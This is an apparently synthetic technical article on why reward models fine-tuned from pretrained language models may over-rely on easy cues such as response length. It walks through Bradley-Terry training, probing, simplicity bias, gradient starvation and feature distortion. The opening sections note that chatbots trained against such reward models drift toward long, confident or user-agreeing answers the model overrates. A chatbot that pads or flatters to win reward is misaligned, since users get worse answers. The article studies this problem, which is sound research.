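# Feature availability in pretrained representations and the shortcuts reward models inherit

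## How a reward model is built from a pretrained language model

A reward model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned to give a single score to a response to a prompt. They train it on comparisons in which people, or sometimes another AI model, mark the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers can then use the score in place of these judgments, either as the training signal when they improve a chatbot by reinforcement learning or to choose the best of N sampled responses (best-of-N sampling). Either way, the chatbot's output shifts towards responses that score highly, including those the reward model overrates.

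Many reward models score a response higher for being long, heavily formatted, confident in tone or in agreement with the user, even where none of this makes the response better. They may have learned this from human raters who like these features. Another possible cause is the pretrained model. Length is easier to extract from its internal representation than correctness, so training may put more weight on length than the preference data justify. If so, reward models that start from the same pretrained model should also share errors.

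### From next-word predictor to score

The starting point, called the base model, is a language model that has been through pretraining only or also through instruction tuning. It processes text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each position it computes a long vector, the hidden state, from that token and everything before it. Normally a final layer turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove this layer and put a much smaller one in its place, the reward head:

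$$r(x, y) = w^\top h_{\text{last}}(x, y) + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h_{\text{last}}$ the hidden state at the last token of the response, $w$ a vector of weights and $b$ a constant. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all the other tokens. The last token is the natural choice because it is the only position at which the model has processed the whole response. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used a similar design for the reward model in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still gives it as the default.

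In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the hidden state has 2,048 entries, so a linear head adds only 2,049 parameters to roughly a billion. In *CRISP* (2026), the head starts from random values, so it initially holds no information about response quality. It can learn to separate good responses from bad ones only if the difference already lies along some direction of the hidden state or fine-tuning puts it there.

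Training uses the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a rater prefers the first response. Write $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the preference pairs:

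$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

When both responses get the same score, the probability is one half and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. The loss falls to 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the other, and to 0.05 if it scores 3 points higher.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. Adding a constant to every score therefore leaves it unchanged, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. With a linear head, the gap equals $w^\top(h_c - h_r)$, where $w$ is the head's weight vector and $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the hidden states for the chosen and rejected responses. Any property on which the responses differ could therefore explain the label, while properties they share cancel out.

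Each pair also has less effect on the weights as the model's score for the chosen response rises above its score for the rejected one. The gradient for each pair includes the factor $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the chosen response's lead. This factor is about 0.05 at a lead of 3 and 0.5 at a tie, and it approaches 1 as the model scores the rejected response further above the chosen one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this a form of hard-example mining, but places the largest gradients at near-ties, although the factor is larger for misranked pairs. If a model reaches a lead of 3 using length alone, further training on that pair does little to teach it about correctness.

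Developers differ in how much of the base model they train. Full fine-tuning, used in *CRISP*, updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) combines such an adapter with a fully trained scoring layer. *OR Else* (2026) freezes the whole base and trains only the head, a small network of about a million parameters instead of a single linear layer.

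According to Lambert, the most common practice is to train a reward model for only one pass over the data (one epoch), because further passes tend to overfit. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also got its best result from one epoch when fine-tuning the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruction model on 82,000 pairs, which is about 320 weight updates at its batch size of 256. But *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained eight of its eighteen best reward models for two epochs.

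Such brief training leaves much of the base model intact. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did better on mathematics than reward models ten times that size built on Llama 3.1, which is consistent with Qwen's own strength in the subject. Useful abilities evidently carry over from the base model, and unwanted tendencies may too.

### What a preference label leaves open

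Suppose a user asks whether boiling tap water removes lead. One response answers no in 37 words, explaining that boiling kills germs but leaves the lead, which becomes slightly more concentrated as some of the water boils off, and recommending a certified filter or bottled water. The other answers yes in 11 words and recommends boiling for five minutes. A rater chooses the longer response, most likely because it is right. But the training label shows only which response was chosen, not why, and the two also differ in many other ways, including the number of sentences, the opening word and the mention of a filter. A reward model can therefore bring the loss on this pair close to zero by scoring either truth or word count.

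Some preference datasets record more than which response won. In HelpSteer2, one of the sources for *Nemotron-Cascade*, annotators rated correctness and verbosity separately, but the Bradley-Terry loss does not use those ratings. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) proposes asking people which features determined their preference. Someone who prefers one mushroom to another and names spice level and colour as the reasons implies that the other features did not matter. Ordinary preference data lack this information, and the reasons behind them vary from rater to rater; *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) gives the example of Reddit users who upvote posts for different unstated reasons. Raters also disagree about which response is better. Those who labelled Ouyang and colleagues' training data agreed with one another 72.6% of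 the time.

This problem is called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which predictor it returns then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed. Eisenstein and colleagues showed that reward modelling is underspecified. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning five separately pretrained models five times each. In summarising Reddit posts, the smallest models averaged 65.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs picked a different best summary out of sixteen more than half the time.

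A reward model can depend on features with no causal role in the task even when its test accuracy is high. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes learned rewards that did so with test accuracy of up to 99.5%.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the training data favour the wrong predictor. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the diagnosis, so the most accurate model had to use them. The same failure occurs in reward modelling when a rater prefers longer responses just because they are longer. A model that rewards length has then learned the labels correctly, and the labels are at fault. Both problems can occur in one dataset, and they need different remedies.

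Imagine 1,000 pairs like the one about lead, each with one correct and one incorrect response of different lengths. The raters care only about correctness but sometimes make mistakes, so they prefer the correct response in 800 pairs. Correctness is the *target feature*, the property that the label is meant to track. Length is a *cue*, a property that correlates with preference but doesn't make a response good. Suppose the longer response is correct in 750 pairs. The raters prefer it in 600 of those and, by mistake, in 50 of the other 250, for a total of 650.

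*Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label. Here it is 80% for correctness and 65% for length. The 350 pairs in which the longer response lost are *conflict pairs*, meaning that following the cue, in this case length, gives the wrong answer. A model that goes purely by length gets only these pairs wrong.

*Reliance* is how much the trained model's score changes when a feature changes and everything else stays fixed. To measure reliance on length, one could add empty sentences to the correct response about lead and see how the score changes. D'Amour and colleagues call this type of test a contrastive evaluation. Length is a *shortcut* if the model relies on it and misjudges responses once the link between length and preference changes, as happens when a chatbot in training starts to pad its answers.

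The other two terms are easy to confuse. *Decodability* is how accurately and easily a small classifier can read a feature from a representation, and researchers can measure it in the base model before any preference training. *Availability* is how readily training picks up a feature, apart from its predictivity, and researchers can observe it only through the effects of training. Decodable features may also be the available ones, which is a reasonable guess but not a certainty.

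### Measuring how easy a feature is to read

The usual tool for measuring decodability is a probe. Researchers freeze the base model, run texts through it, collect the hidden states and train a separate classifier to predict some property from them, say which of two responses is longer. If the classifier is linear, it is a linear probe. (A reward model with a frozen base and a linear head is itself a linear probe, with preference as the property.)

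Probe accuracy is hard to interpret. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a score of 87.8, whose meaning depends on the baseline, because probes do surprisingly well even on the hidden states of networks with random weights. A flexible probe can also memorise its training set. To catch this, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, which give each word an arbitrary label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising.

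Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, showed that a probe's accuracy can be misleading. They probed the lowest layer of ELMo, an early pretrained language model, and reached 93.7% accuracy on real part-of-speech labels and 96.3% on arbitrary labels. Judged by accuracy alone, the layer would seem to encode the arbitrary labels better than parts of speech.

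Their alternative is to count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. In the version known as online coding, sender and receiver agree beforehand on a type of probe, a training procedure and a random seed. The sender transmits a first small block of labels with no compression. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block, so that a label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on. With $n$ labels from $K$ classes and block boundaries $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total is

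$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where, in this formula only, $x$ stands for the representations and $y$ for the labels, and $\theta_i$ is the probe after training on the first $t_i$ labels.

If a probe learning 10,000 yes-or-no labels needs only ten examples before it puts 99% probability on the right answer each time, encoding all the labels takes about 155 bits. If it stays at chance until it has seen half the data and then becomes just as good, encoding them takes about 5,070 bits. The final accuracy is the same in both cases. *Extractability* refers to how easily the probe reaches that accuracy, and a feature is more extractable when the encoding takes fewer bits.

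On the ELMo layer, the real labels took 173 kilobits and the arbitrary ones 302, so description length correctly ranked the real labels as easier to learn. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at that layer ranked the two tasks in the wrong order eight times, while description length never did. Description length also suits reward models because their training is brief, so what a classifier can learn from few examples is probably more relevant than what it can learn eventually.

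Probing a base model does not show which features a model trained from it will use. Belinkov describes experiments, run with Ravichander and Hovy, in which a property had the same value in every training example and so was useless for the task. A probe could still learn to predict that property from the trained model.

### The hypothesis in four links

The claim that reward models inherit shortcuts from their base models breaks down into four links:

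1. The cue is decodable from the base model before any preference training.
2. The cue correlates with the preference labels.
3. Fine-tuning gives the cue more weight than its predictivity warrants.
4. Reward models built on the same base do this in the same way.

The first two are easy to check with a probe and a count, but neither proves much by itself. For example, the language of a response is surely decodable, but it cannot affect the loss if both responses in every pair are in English.

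The argument depends mostly on link 3, where the difficulty is the word "warrants". In the 1,000 pairs above, length has no effect on the raters once correctness is known, so a model with perfect access to correctness should give length no weight. Suppose instead that the model can detect correctness with only 70% reliability, with errors unrelated to length. When its estimate favours the shorter response, the longer one is still correct with probability 56%, because the longer response is correct in so many of the pairs. The best policy is therefore to pick the longer response every time, and a reward model could follow length on every pair without any bias in training. Simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to use simple features even when complex ones predict as well or better, would have to appear as an effect beyond this one.

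*Nemotron-Cascade* reports that among Qwen2.5 reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the smaller ones relied more on the style of a response than on its overall quality. This could be because training overweights style in small models, or because small models are just worse at detecting quality. Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment that holds the features' predictivity fixed and varies how easy they are to decode.

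Link 4 has its own confound, because two reward models trained on the same comparisons can pick up the same error from the data. Eisenstein and colleagues controlled for this by keeping the preference data and architecture the same and changing only the pretraining seed, which also sets the sample of pretraining text. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, models from the same pretraining run scored its picks higher than models from other runs did.

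## Theory: why training favours features that are easy to pick up

There is a theoretical literature on the third link in the hypothesis, that training gives an easy cue more weight than its predictivity warrants. It deals mostly with small networks, where researchers can separately control how well each feature predicts the label and how easy it is to learn. These networks classify points or images instead of scoring responses, but several train on essentially the same loss as a reward model.

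### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from it. If every positive example lies above zero on some coordinate and every negative one below, the boundary needs one piece, a threshold at zero. If the classes alternate in five bands along the coordinate, the boundary needs four pieces.

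One of Shah and colleagues' datasets had 50 coordinates, one simple and 49 with five bands. Each predicted the label perfectly, so a network could have used any of them. To find out which ones the trained networks used, the researchers replaced a coordinate's value with the value from a randomly chosen example. Scrambling the simple coordinate reduced the AUC to 0.5, which is chance, while scrambling all 49 others left it at 1.0. Networks trained on images that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph of a car or truck likewise used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

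Ignoring the other features did not reduce accuracy here on ordinary test data, because the simple one was perfect. Shah and colleagues therefore added noise to the simple coordinate until it could give at most 95% accuracy, while the banded ones still gave 100%. The networks still used only the simple coordinate. This case resembles length and correctness, since the easier feature is also the less predictive one. Averaging several networks did not remove the bias.

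Shah and colleagues also proved that the bias occurs in networks with one hidden layer, using a simplified dataset with one simple coordinate, one three-band coordinate and noise. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) replaces such hand-built features with a general definition and shows the bias in the same kind of network.

The number of pieces a boundary needs depends on how the inputs are represented. The networks above started from random weights and raw inputs, whereas a reward model starts from a language model's hidden states. Pretraining may already have turned a complicated property into one that a single threshold can separate. Whether a feature is simple for a reward model therefore depends on how simple it is in the base model's representation.

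In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that when two features predicted the label equally well, a trained image network usually represented one more strongly, typically the one that was easier to decode linearly before training. Some networks also relied on a less predictive feature because it was linearly related to the label and the more predictive feature was not. These networks started from random weights. The inherited-shortcut hypothesis assumes that the same rule holds when training starts from a pretrained model.

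### Gradient starvation

One explanation for such neglect is that learning one feature removes the training signal for the rest. Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues named this *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They considered inputs with two features, one present in every example of a class and the other in only some of them. Once the network detects the frequent feature, it learns the rarer one more slowly.

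Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the idea in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) for networks with the loss $\log(1 + e^{-y\hat{y}})$, where $\hat{y}$ is the network's output and $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. This is the Bradley-Terry loss when $y = +1$ and $\hat{y}$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's.

Their simplest demonstration used points in a plane and a network with 500 hidden units. In one version, no straight line could separate the two classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a vertical line could just separate the classes, with a margin of 0.1, and the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a switch to the Adam optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

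For the general result, they write down how the output on each training example changes with each weight at the start of training. A standard matrix factorisation (the singular value decomposition) splits this table into independent directions, which they call features. Each feature $j$ has a strength $s_j$, and $z_j^*$ is how strongly the network responds to it at the end of training. If two features occur in overlapping examples and the first is stronger, then

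$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d s_1^2} < 0$$

Making the strong feature stronger reduces how much the network learns about the weak one. The proof assumes two features, a network wide enough to behave linearly in its weights, and weight decay in the loss.

How much gradient starvation matters for a reward model depends on how well the cue predicts the labels. Suppose the model has fully fitted a yes-or-no cue with predictivity $\rho$ and has learned nothing else. It then assigns probability $\rho$ to the response that the cue favours. The gradient factor $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$ is $1 - \rho$ in pairs where the cue is right, which make up a share $\rho$ of the total, and $\rho$ in the conflict pairs, where the cue is wrong. Its average is therefore $2\rho(1-\rho)$, compared with one half at the start of training. If the target feature is independent of the cue given the label, its gradient has shrunk to $4\rho(1-\rho)$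 times its initial size.

For a cue that is right 99% of the time, only 4% of the gradient remains. Length is right in 65% of the 1,000 pairs about lead, which leaves 91%. A single weak cue hardly starves other features, because the conflict pairs keep correcting the model. Strong starvation requires a cue, or a combination of cues, that fits nearly all the training pairs, and human preference labels are probably too noisy for that unless the model memorises them.

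### Setting availability and predictivity separately

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) points out that a feature can be "strong" in Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem because it predicts the label well or because it is easy to extract. The paper's experiments set predictiveness and ease of extraction independently.

Each of their examples has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and two hidden numbers, a shortcut $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. They draw these from a Gaussian distribution centred on $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_c$:

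$$\begin{pmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{pmatrix} \Big|\; y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\left( \begin{pmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \right)$$

A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label, which depends only on $\mu$. It is 0.90 when $\mu = 1.28$ and 0.85 when $\mu = 1.04$.

The network does not see $z_s$ and $z_c$ directly. Each number multiplies a random direction $w$ in a 100-dimensional space, and the input is the sum:

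$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

The factor $\alpha$ is the feature's *amplification*. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without changing how well it predicts the label. The second way to alter availability is *nesting*, which passes a feature through several layers of a random nonlinear network before adding it to the sum. This preserves the information, but the trained network has to undo those layers to recover it.

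To allow for the reliance that the data justify, Hermann and colleagues compare each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier:

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{network}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

They measure reliance by testing the network on a grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$. Reliance is how closely the network's decisions follow the sign of $z_s$ minus how closely they follow the sign of $z_c$, and it ranges from $-1$ (core feature only) to $+1$ (shortcut only). Subtracting the optimal value from this score tests the third link directly.

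The default network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) and trained for 100 epochs on 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, the network favoured the more amplified one. With the shortcut at 0.85, the core feature at 0.90 and the shortcut amplified 64-fold, the bias was 0.53.

For these settings, the optimal classifier's reliance is about $-0.67$, which means that it relies mainly on the core feature. A bias of 0.53 moves the network to about $-0.14$, so it relies on the two features almost equally. This is a large error, but it is less extreme than the total neglect that Shah and colleagues found.

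On the same data, the bias grew with the number of network layers. It was also larger with nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) than in a purely linear network of the same size. As expected, networks also favoured less deeply nested features.

Hermann and colleagues then repeated the test with images in which a circle's colour encoded the shortcut and a square's colour encoded the core feature. ResNet-18, a standard image network, was biased towards the circle's colour when the circle was four times as large as the square, even if the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's. They also tested photographs of birds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99 while making the background progressively more predictive. Accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier.

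### The kernel results

The difference between linear and nonlinear networks also has a theoretical explanation, which uses the neural tangent kernel. When a network is extremely wide, its weights barely move during training, and its behaviour matches a form of regression based on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. That measure is the kernel. For a linear network it is the ordinary dot product. For a two-layer ReLU network it is

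$$k(x_1, x_2) = \|x_1\|\,\|x_2\|\, h(u), \qquad h(u) = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(u(\pi - \arccos u) + \sqrt{1-u^2}\right)$$

where $u$ is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs.

Hermann and colleagues measure how much the learned function changes when they rescale one feature slightly. They compute the overlap between the original function and the rescaled one, and define the sensitivity $\zeta_i$ as a derivative of that overlap with respect to the scale of feature $i$. A network has an availability bias if it is more sensitive to the feature with the larger amplitude.

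In a linear network the two sensitivities are always equal, whatever the amplitudes, so there is no availability bias. In a ReLU network they are equal for the first eight derivatives and differ at the ninth:

$$|\zeta_1| - |\zeta_2| = \frac{5670}{\|A\mu\|^{18}}\,(a_1 a_2 \mu_1 \mu_2)^8\,\big(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2\big)$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the amplitudes, and $A\mu$ is the vector with entries $a_1\mu_1$ and $a_2\mu_2$. Everything before the last bracket is positive, so the bias runs towards the more available feature exactly when

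$$\big(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2\big)(a_1 - a_2) > 0$$

Equally predictive features always satisfy this condition if their amplitudes differ. A less predictive feature needs enough extra amplitude to make up for its smaller $\mu$. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.90, the shortcut needs 1.24 times the core feature's amplitude. In the pairs about lead, where length has a predictivity of 0.65 and correctness 0.80, length needs about 2.2 times the amplitude of correctness. Below the threshold, the bias favours the less available feature.

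The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, since a difference that appears only in the ninth derivative is tiny for small changes of scale. The proof also replaces $h(u)$ with the quadratic $\frac{815}{3072}(1+u)^2$ and assumes that the spread of the data within each class is close to zero. Simulations with the true ReLU kernel showed the same pattern, but they also used very little spread (a standard deviation of 0.01). The assumption about spread matters more for the linear result, because if each class is almost a single point, a linear network has only one direction to learn and there is hardly any room for a bias.

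### The reward head is linear

The kernel result does not rule out availability bias in reward models, even though the reward head is usually linear. The theorem is about networks that are linear throughout, whereas full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation also change the many nonlinear layers beneath the head.

That answer fails when developers freeze the base model and train only a linear head. But the availability of the background still mattered when Hermann and colleagues did this with an image model. They froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) and trained a new final layer for 15 epochs to classify the birds. The classifier relied more on the bird when they enlarged the bird, masked parts of the background or added noise to the background.

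There is also a reason to expect bias from the head alone, namely that training stops early. Suppose that a linear head sees two yes-or-no features of each preference pair:

- The cue moves the hidden state by 4 units towards whichever response it favours, and it favours the chosen response in 70% of pairs.
- The target feature moves the hidden state by 1 unit and favours the chosen response in 90% of pairs.

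The two are independent given the label, and both weights start at zero.

At the start, every pair has the same gradient factor of one half, so the gradient for each weight is half the average difference between the chosen and the rejected response along that feature. This average difference is $4 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 1.6$ for the cue and $1 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 0.8$ for the target, so after one small step the weight on the cue is twice the weight on the target.

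A feature's effect on the score gap is its weight multiplied by its amplitude. Amplitude also scales the gradient that sets the weight, so the effect grows with the square of the amplitude. The cue therefore contributes in proportion to $16 \times 0.4 = 6.4$ and the target in proportion to $1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$, a ratio of 8 to 1. If the amplitudes were equal, the target would contribute twice as much as the cue.

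At convergence, amplitude no longer matters. The contributions settle at the log-odds that the data support, which are $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ for the cue and $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ for the target. (The weight on the cue is then only 0.21, because the amplitude of 4 does the rest.) In between, with steps on the full dataset and a learning rate of 0.1, training goes like this:

| Step | Cue's contribution | Target's contribution | Accuracy |
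|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 70% |
| 27 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Convergence | 0.85 | 2.20 | 90% |

Until step 27, the model follows the cue whenever the two features disagree, so it misranks every conflict pair in which the target favours the chosen response. The cue's contribution comes within 10% of its final value by step 7, while the target's takes about 220 steps. Changing the learning rate changes these step counts but not the order in which the model learns the features.

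The model still learns the target in this example, since by the formula above a cue with 70% predictivity leaves 84% of the target's gradient intact. But it learns the target more slowly, which matters if training ends after one pass through the data. The slower learning also means that high accuracy does not show that the weights have settled. Accuracy reaches 90% at step 27, when the target's contribution is still only a third of its final size.

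In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) observed the same order in a nonlinear network trained to sort handwritten digits into two groups, with colour as the shortcut. The network picked up colour rapidly, and digit shape became dominant only later.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that linear networks favour shortcuts even after convergence. They assume that the data form clusters, most of them large and containing the shortcut, with a few small ones that contradict it. If the cluster centres $\mu_k$ are at right angles to each other, the weight that a linear network trained on squared error gives to the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

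$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \|\mu_k\|}{\sum_i \pi_i \sigma_i^2 + \pi_k \|\mu_k\|^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance within cluster $i$. With no variance, the shares cancel and all clusters count equally, in line with the result for linear networks in Hermann and colleagues. With centres of length 1 and a variance of 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05.

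The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Lim and colleagues' formula is the least-squares optimum for the data, so by that standard the larger weight on common clusters is correct. Hermann and colleagues measure bias as a model's reliance on a feature minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it. Lim and colleagues therefore show that a network can fail on rare conflicting examples without any excess preference for easy features.

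### Measuring availability in a trained network

Amplification is something an experimenter sets, and nobody can read it off a real dataset. Lim and colleagues propose a measure that does work on real data. They take a sample of training examples and compute, for every two examples, how similar their gradients are. The results form a matrix $K$. For any way $g$ of labelling the examples with $+1$ and $-1$, the availability is

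$$A(K, g) = \frac{g^\top K g}{\|g\|^2\, \|K\|_F}$$

with $\|K\|_F$ as the overall size of the matrix. The value is high if examples with the same label push the weights in the same direction, because learning from one of them then helps with the others. A network learns such a labelling fast.

On the bird photographs and on a dataset of celebrity faces, the shortcut labelling was more available than the true one, but the differences were small. For the birds, after 1,000 updates with squared error, the gap was 0.018, with a spread of 0.008 over five runs. With cross-entropy it was 0.015 with a spread of 0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero. Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels for these datasets by looking at what the trained network predicted, which guaranteed that the labels would match the predictions but not that they would be more available.

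Two further experiments varied the shortcut itself. In one, the shortcut was a small patch in the corner of a digit image, and its availability rose as the patch grew from 1 to 7 pixels across. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues, since enlarging the patch is one way to amplify it. In the other, Lim and colleagues varied how strongly the shortcut correlated with the true label, and availability rose with the correlation.

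If measured availability rises with predictivity, as the second result suggests, the two cannot be cleanly separated outside a synthetic dataset. A researcher who finds that length is highly available in a trained reward model cannot tell how much of this is because length is easy to read and how much is because raters prefer long answers. Measuring extractability in the base model before reward training, on data where the cue is unrelated to preference, avoids part of the problem.

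### Which assumptions fail for a fine-tuned transformer

Reward models violate most of the conditions under which these results hold. The kernel theory assumes that training changes only how the network combines features, not the features themselves. Li and colleagues dispute this even for ordinary networks, and full fine-tuning can alter pretrained features enough to damage them (feature distortion). The assumption is more plausible for a brief fine-tuning run that barely changes the weights. The relevant kernel would then be that of the pretrained model, whereas Hermann and colleagues derived their formula for a randomly initialised network.

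Their theory also covers only two features and two fully connected layers. A transformer has dozens of layers with attention, and responses differ in many correlated ways. Several weak cues that agree could together fit the labels much better than length alone, which would make starvation more severe than the single-cue calculation suggests.

Language models are also usually trained with a different optimiser, Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. In the worked example, Adam would move both weights by the same amount at first, so the cue's initial advantage would be 4 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. Batch size may matter too. Li and colleagues derive that training on the full dataset at every step favours the shortcut, while training on small random batches, as reward modelling does, favours the core feature. They assume that the network already contains a separate subnetwork for each feature,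 which is doubtful for a pretrained transformer.

The most important difference is the starting point, and Lim and colleagues provide some evidence of its effect. They trained ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats in photographs where 95% of the cats were dark and 95% of the dogs were light. When training started from random weights, the colour-based shortcut was more available than the true label, and the network relied on the shortcut. After pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, the true label was more available, and the network relied mostly on that. Pretraining can therefore make the target feature easier to learn than the shortcut. Whether it makes a response's correctness easier to learn than its length depends on the base model.

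## Theory and image experiments: what fine-tuning does to the features it starts from

A reward model may not make good use of the difference between correct and incorrect responses, even if its base model's hidden states separate them. Fine-tuning usually changes the hidden states while it fits the head, and the preference pairs alone determine both changes. Most of the basic research on this dates from 2022 and 2023 and concerns image classifiers.

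### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the base and trains only a new linear head. Their theory uses a model with no nonlinear units. A matrix $B$ turns the input $x$ into a representation $Bx$, and the head $v$ turns that into an output:

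$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

For a training example with correct output $y$, let $e = f(x) - y$ be the error. With squared loss, the gradients are

$$\nabla_B = 2e\, v x^\top, \qquad \nabla_v = 2e\, Bx$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input $x$, then $x^\top u = 0$, so no update to $B$ changes $Bu$. Fine-tuning therefore changes the representation of inputs like the training data, while inputs along $u$ keep their pretrained representation. The same head is used for both, so as it adapts to the changed representation, it stops fitting inputs along $u$, an effect called *feature distortion*.

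Suppose inputs have two coordinates, the correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and the representation is a single number that starts as $x_1 + x_2$. This pretrained feature is perfect, because a head of $v = 2$ gives the correct output for every input. In the training data, however, $x_2$ is always zero.

Linear probing learns $v = 2$, which gets the weights on both coordinates right. Fine-tuning from $v = 0$ in very small steps changes the head and the representation together, ending with $v = 1.25$ and a representation of $1.60x_1 + x_2$. The output is then $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$, which fits the training data perfectly but is wrong when $x_2$ varies. Stopping early doesn't help, because the weight on $x_2$ only rises from 0 to 1.25 during training and the correct weight is 2. Fitting a new head to the fine-tuned representation doesn't help either, because the correct weight on $x_1$ now requires $v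 = 1.25$, while the correct weight on $x_2$ still requires $v = 2$.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the error outside the training directions, which holds throughout fine-tuning. The bound is highest when the pretrained features are accurate and the head starts far from the best one, as a random head usually does.

For a reward model of this linear form, the Bradley-Terry loss gives

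$$\nabla_B = -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\, v\,(x_c - x_r)^\top$$

where $x_c$ and $x_r$ are the inputs for the chosen and rejected responses and $\Delta$ is the gap between their scores. The representation therefore changes only along directions in which the two responses of some pair differ. However varied the prompts are, a property that never differs within a pair has no effect on it.

### Training the head first

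Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to train the head with the base frozen and then fine-tune the whole model. The errors are already small when the second stage begins, so the representation barely changes. In the two-coordinate example, the first stage reaches $v = 2$, where the training error is zero, so the second stage changes nothing.

They tested all three methods with pretrained image models. The averages below cover six datasets for familiar images and ten for shifted ones, which differ from the training data in some systematic way:

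| Method | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The difference could be large. Models trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings reached 55.5% accuracy with full fine-tuning and 79.7% with linear probing.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. On one animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the representations of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that shifted images move less, and in the linear model an input at right angles to the training data would not move at all. But here the shifted images moved 89% as far as the familiar ones. Training the head first reduced both distances to about 0.001.

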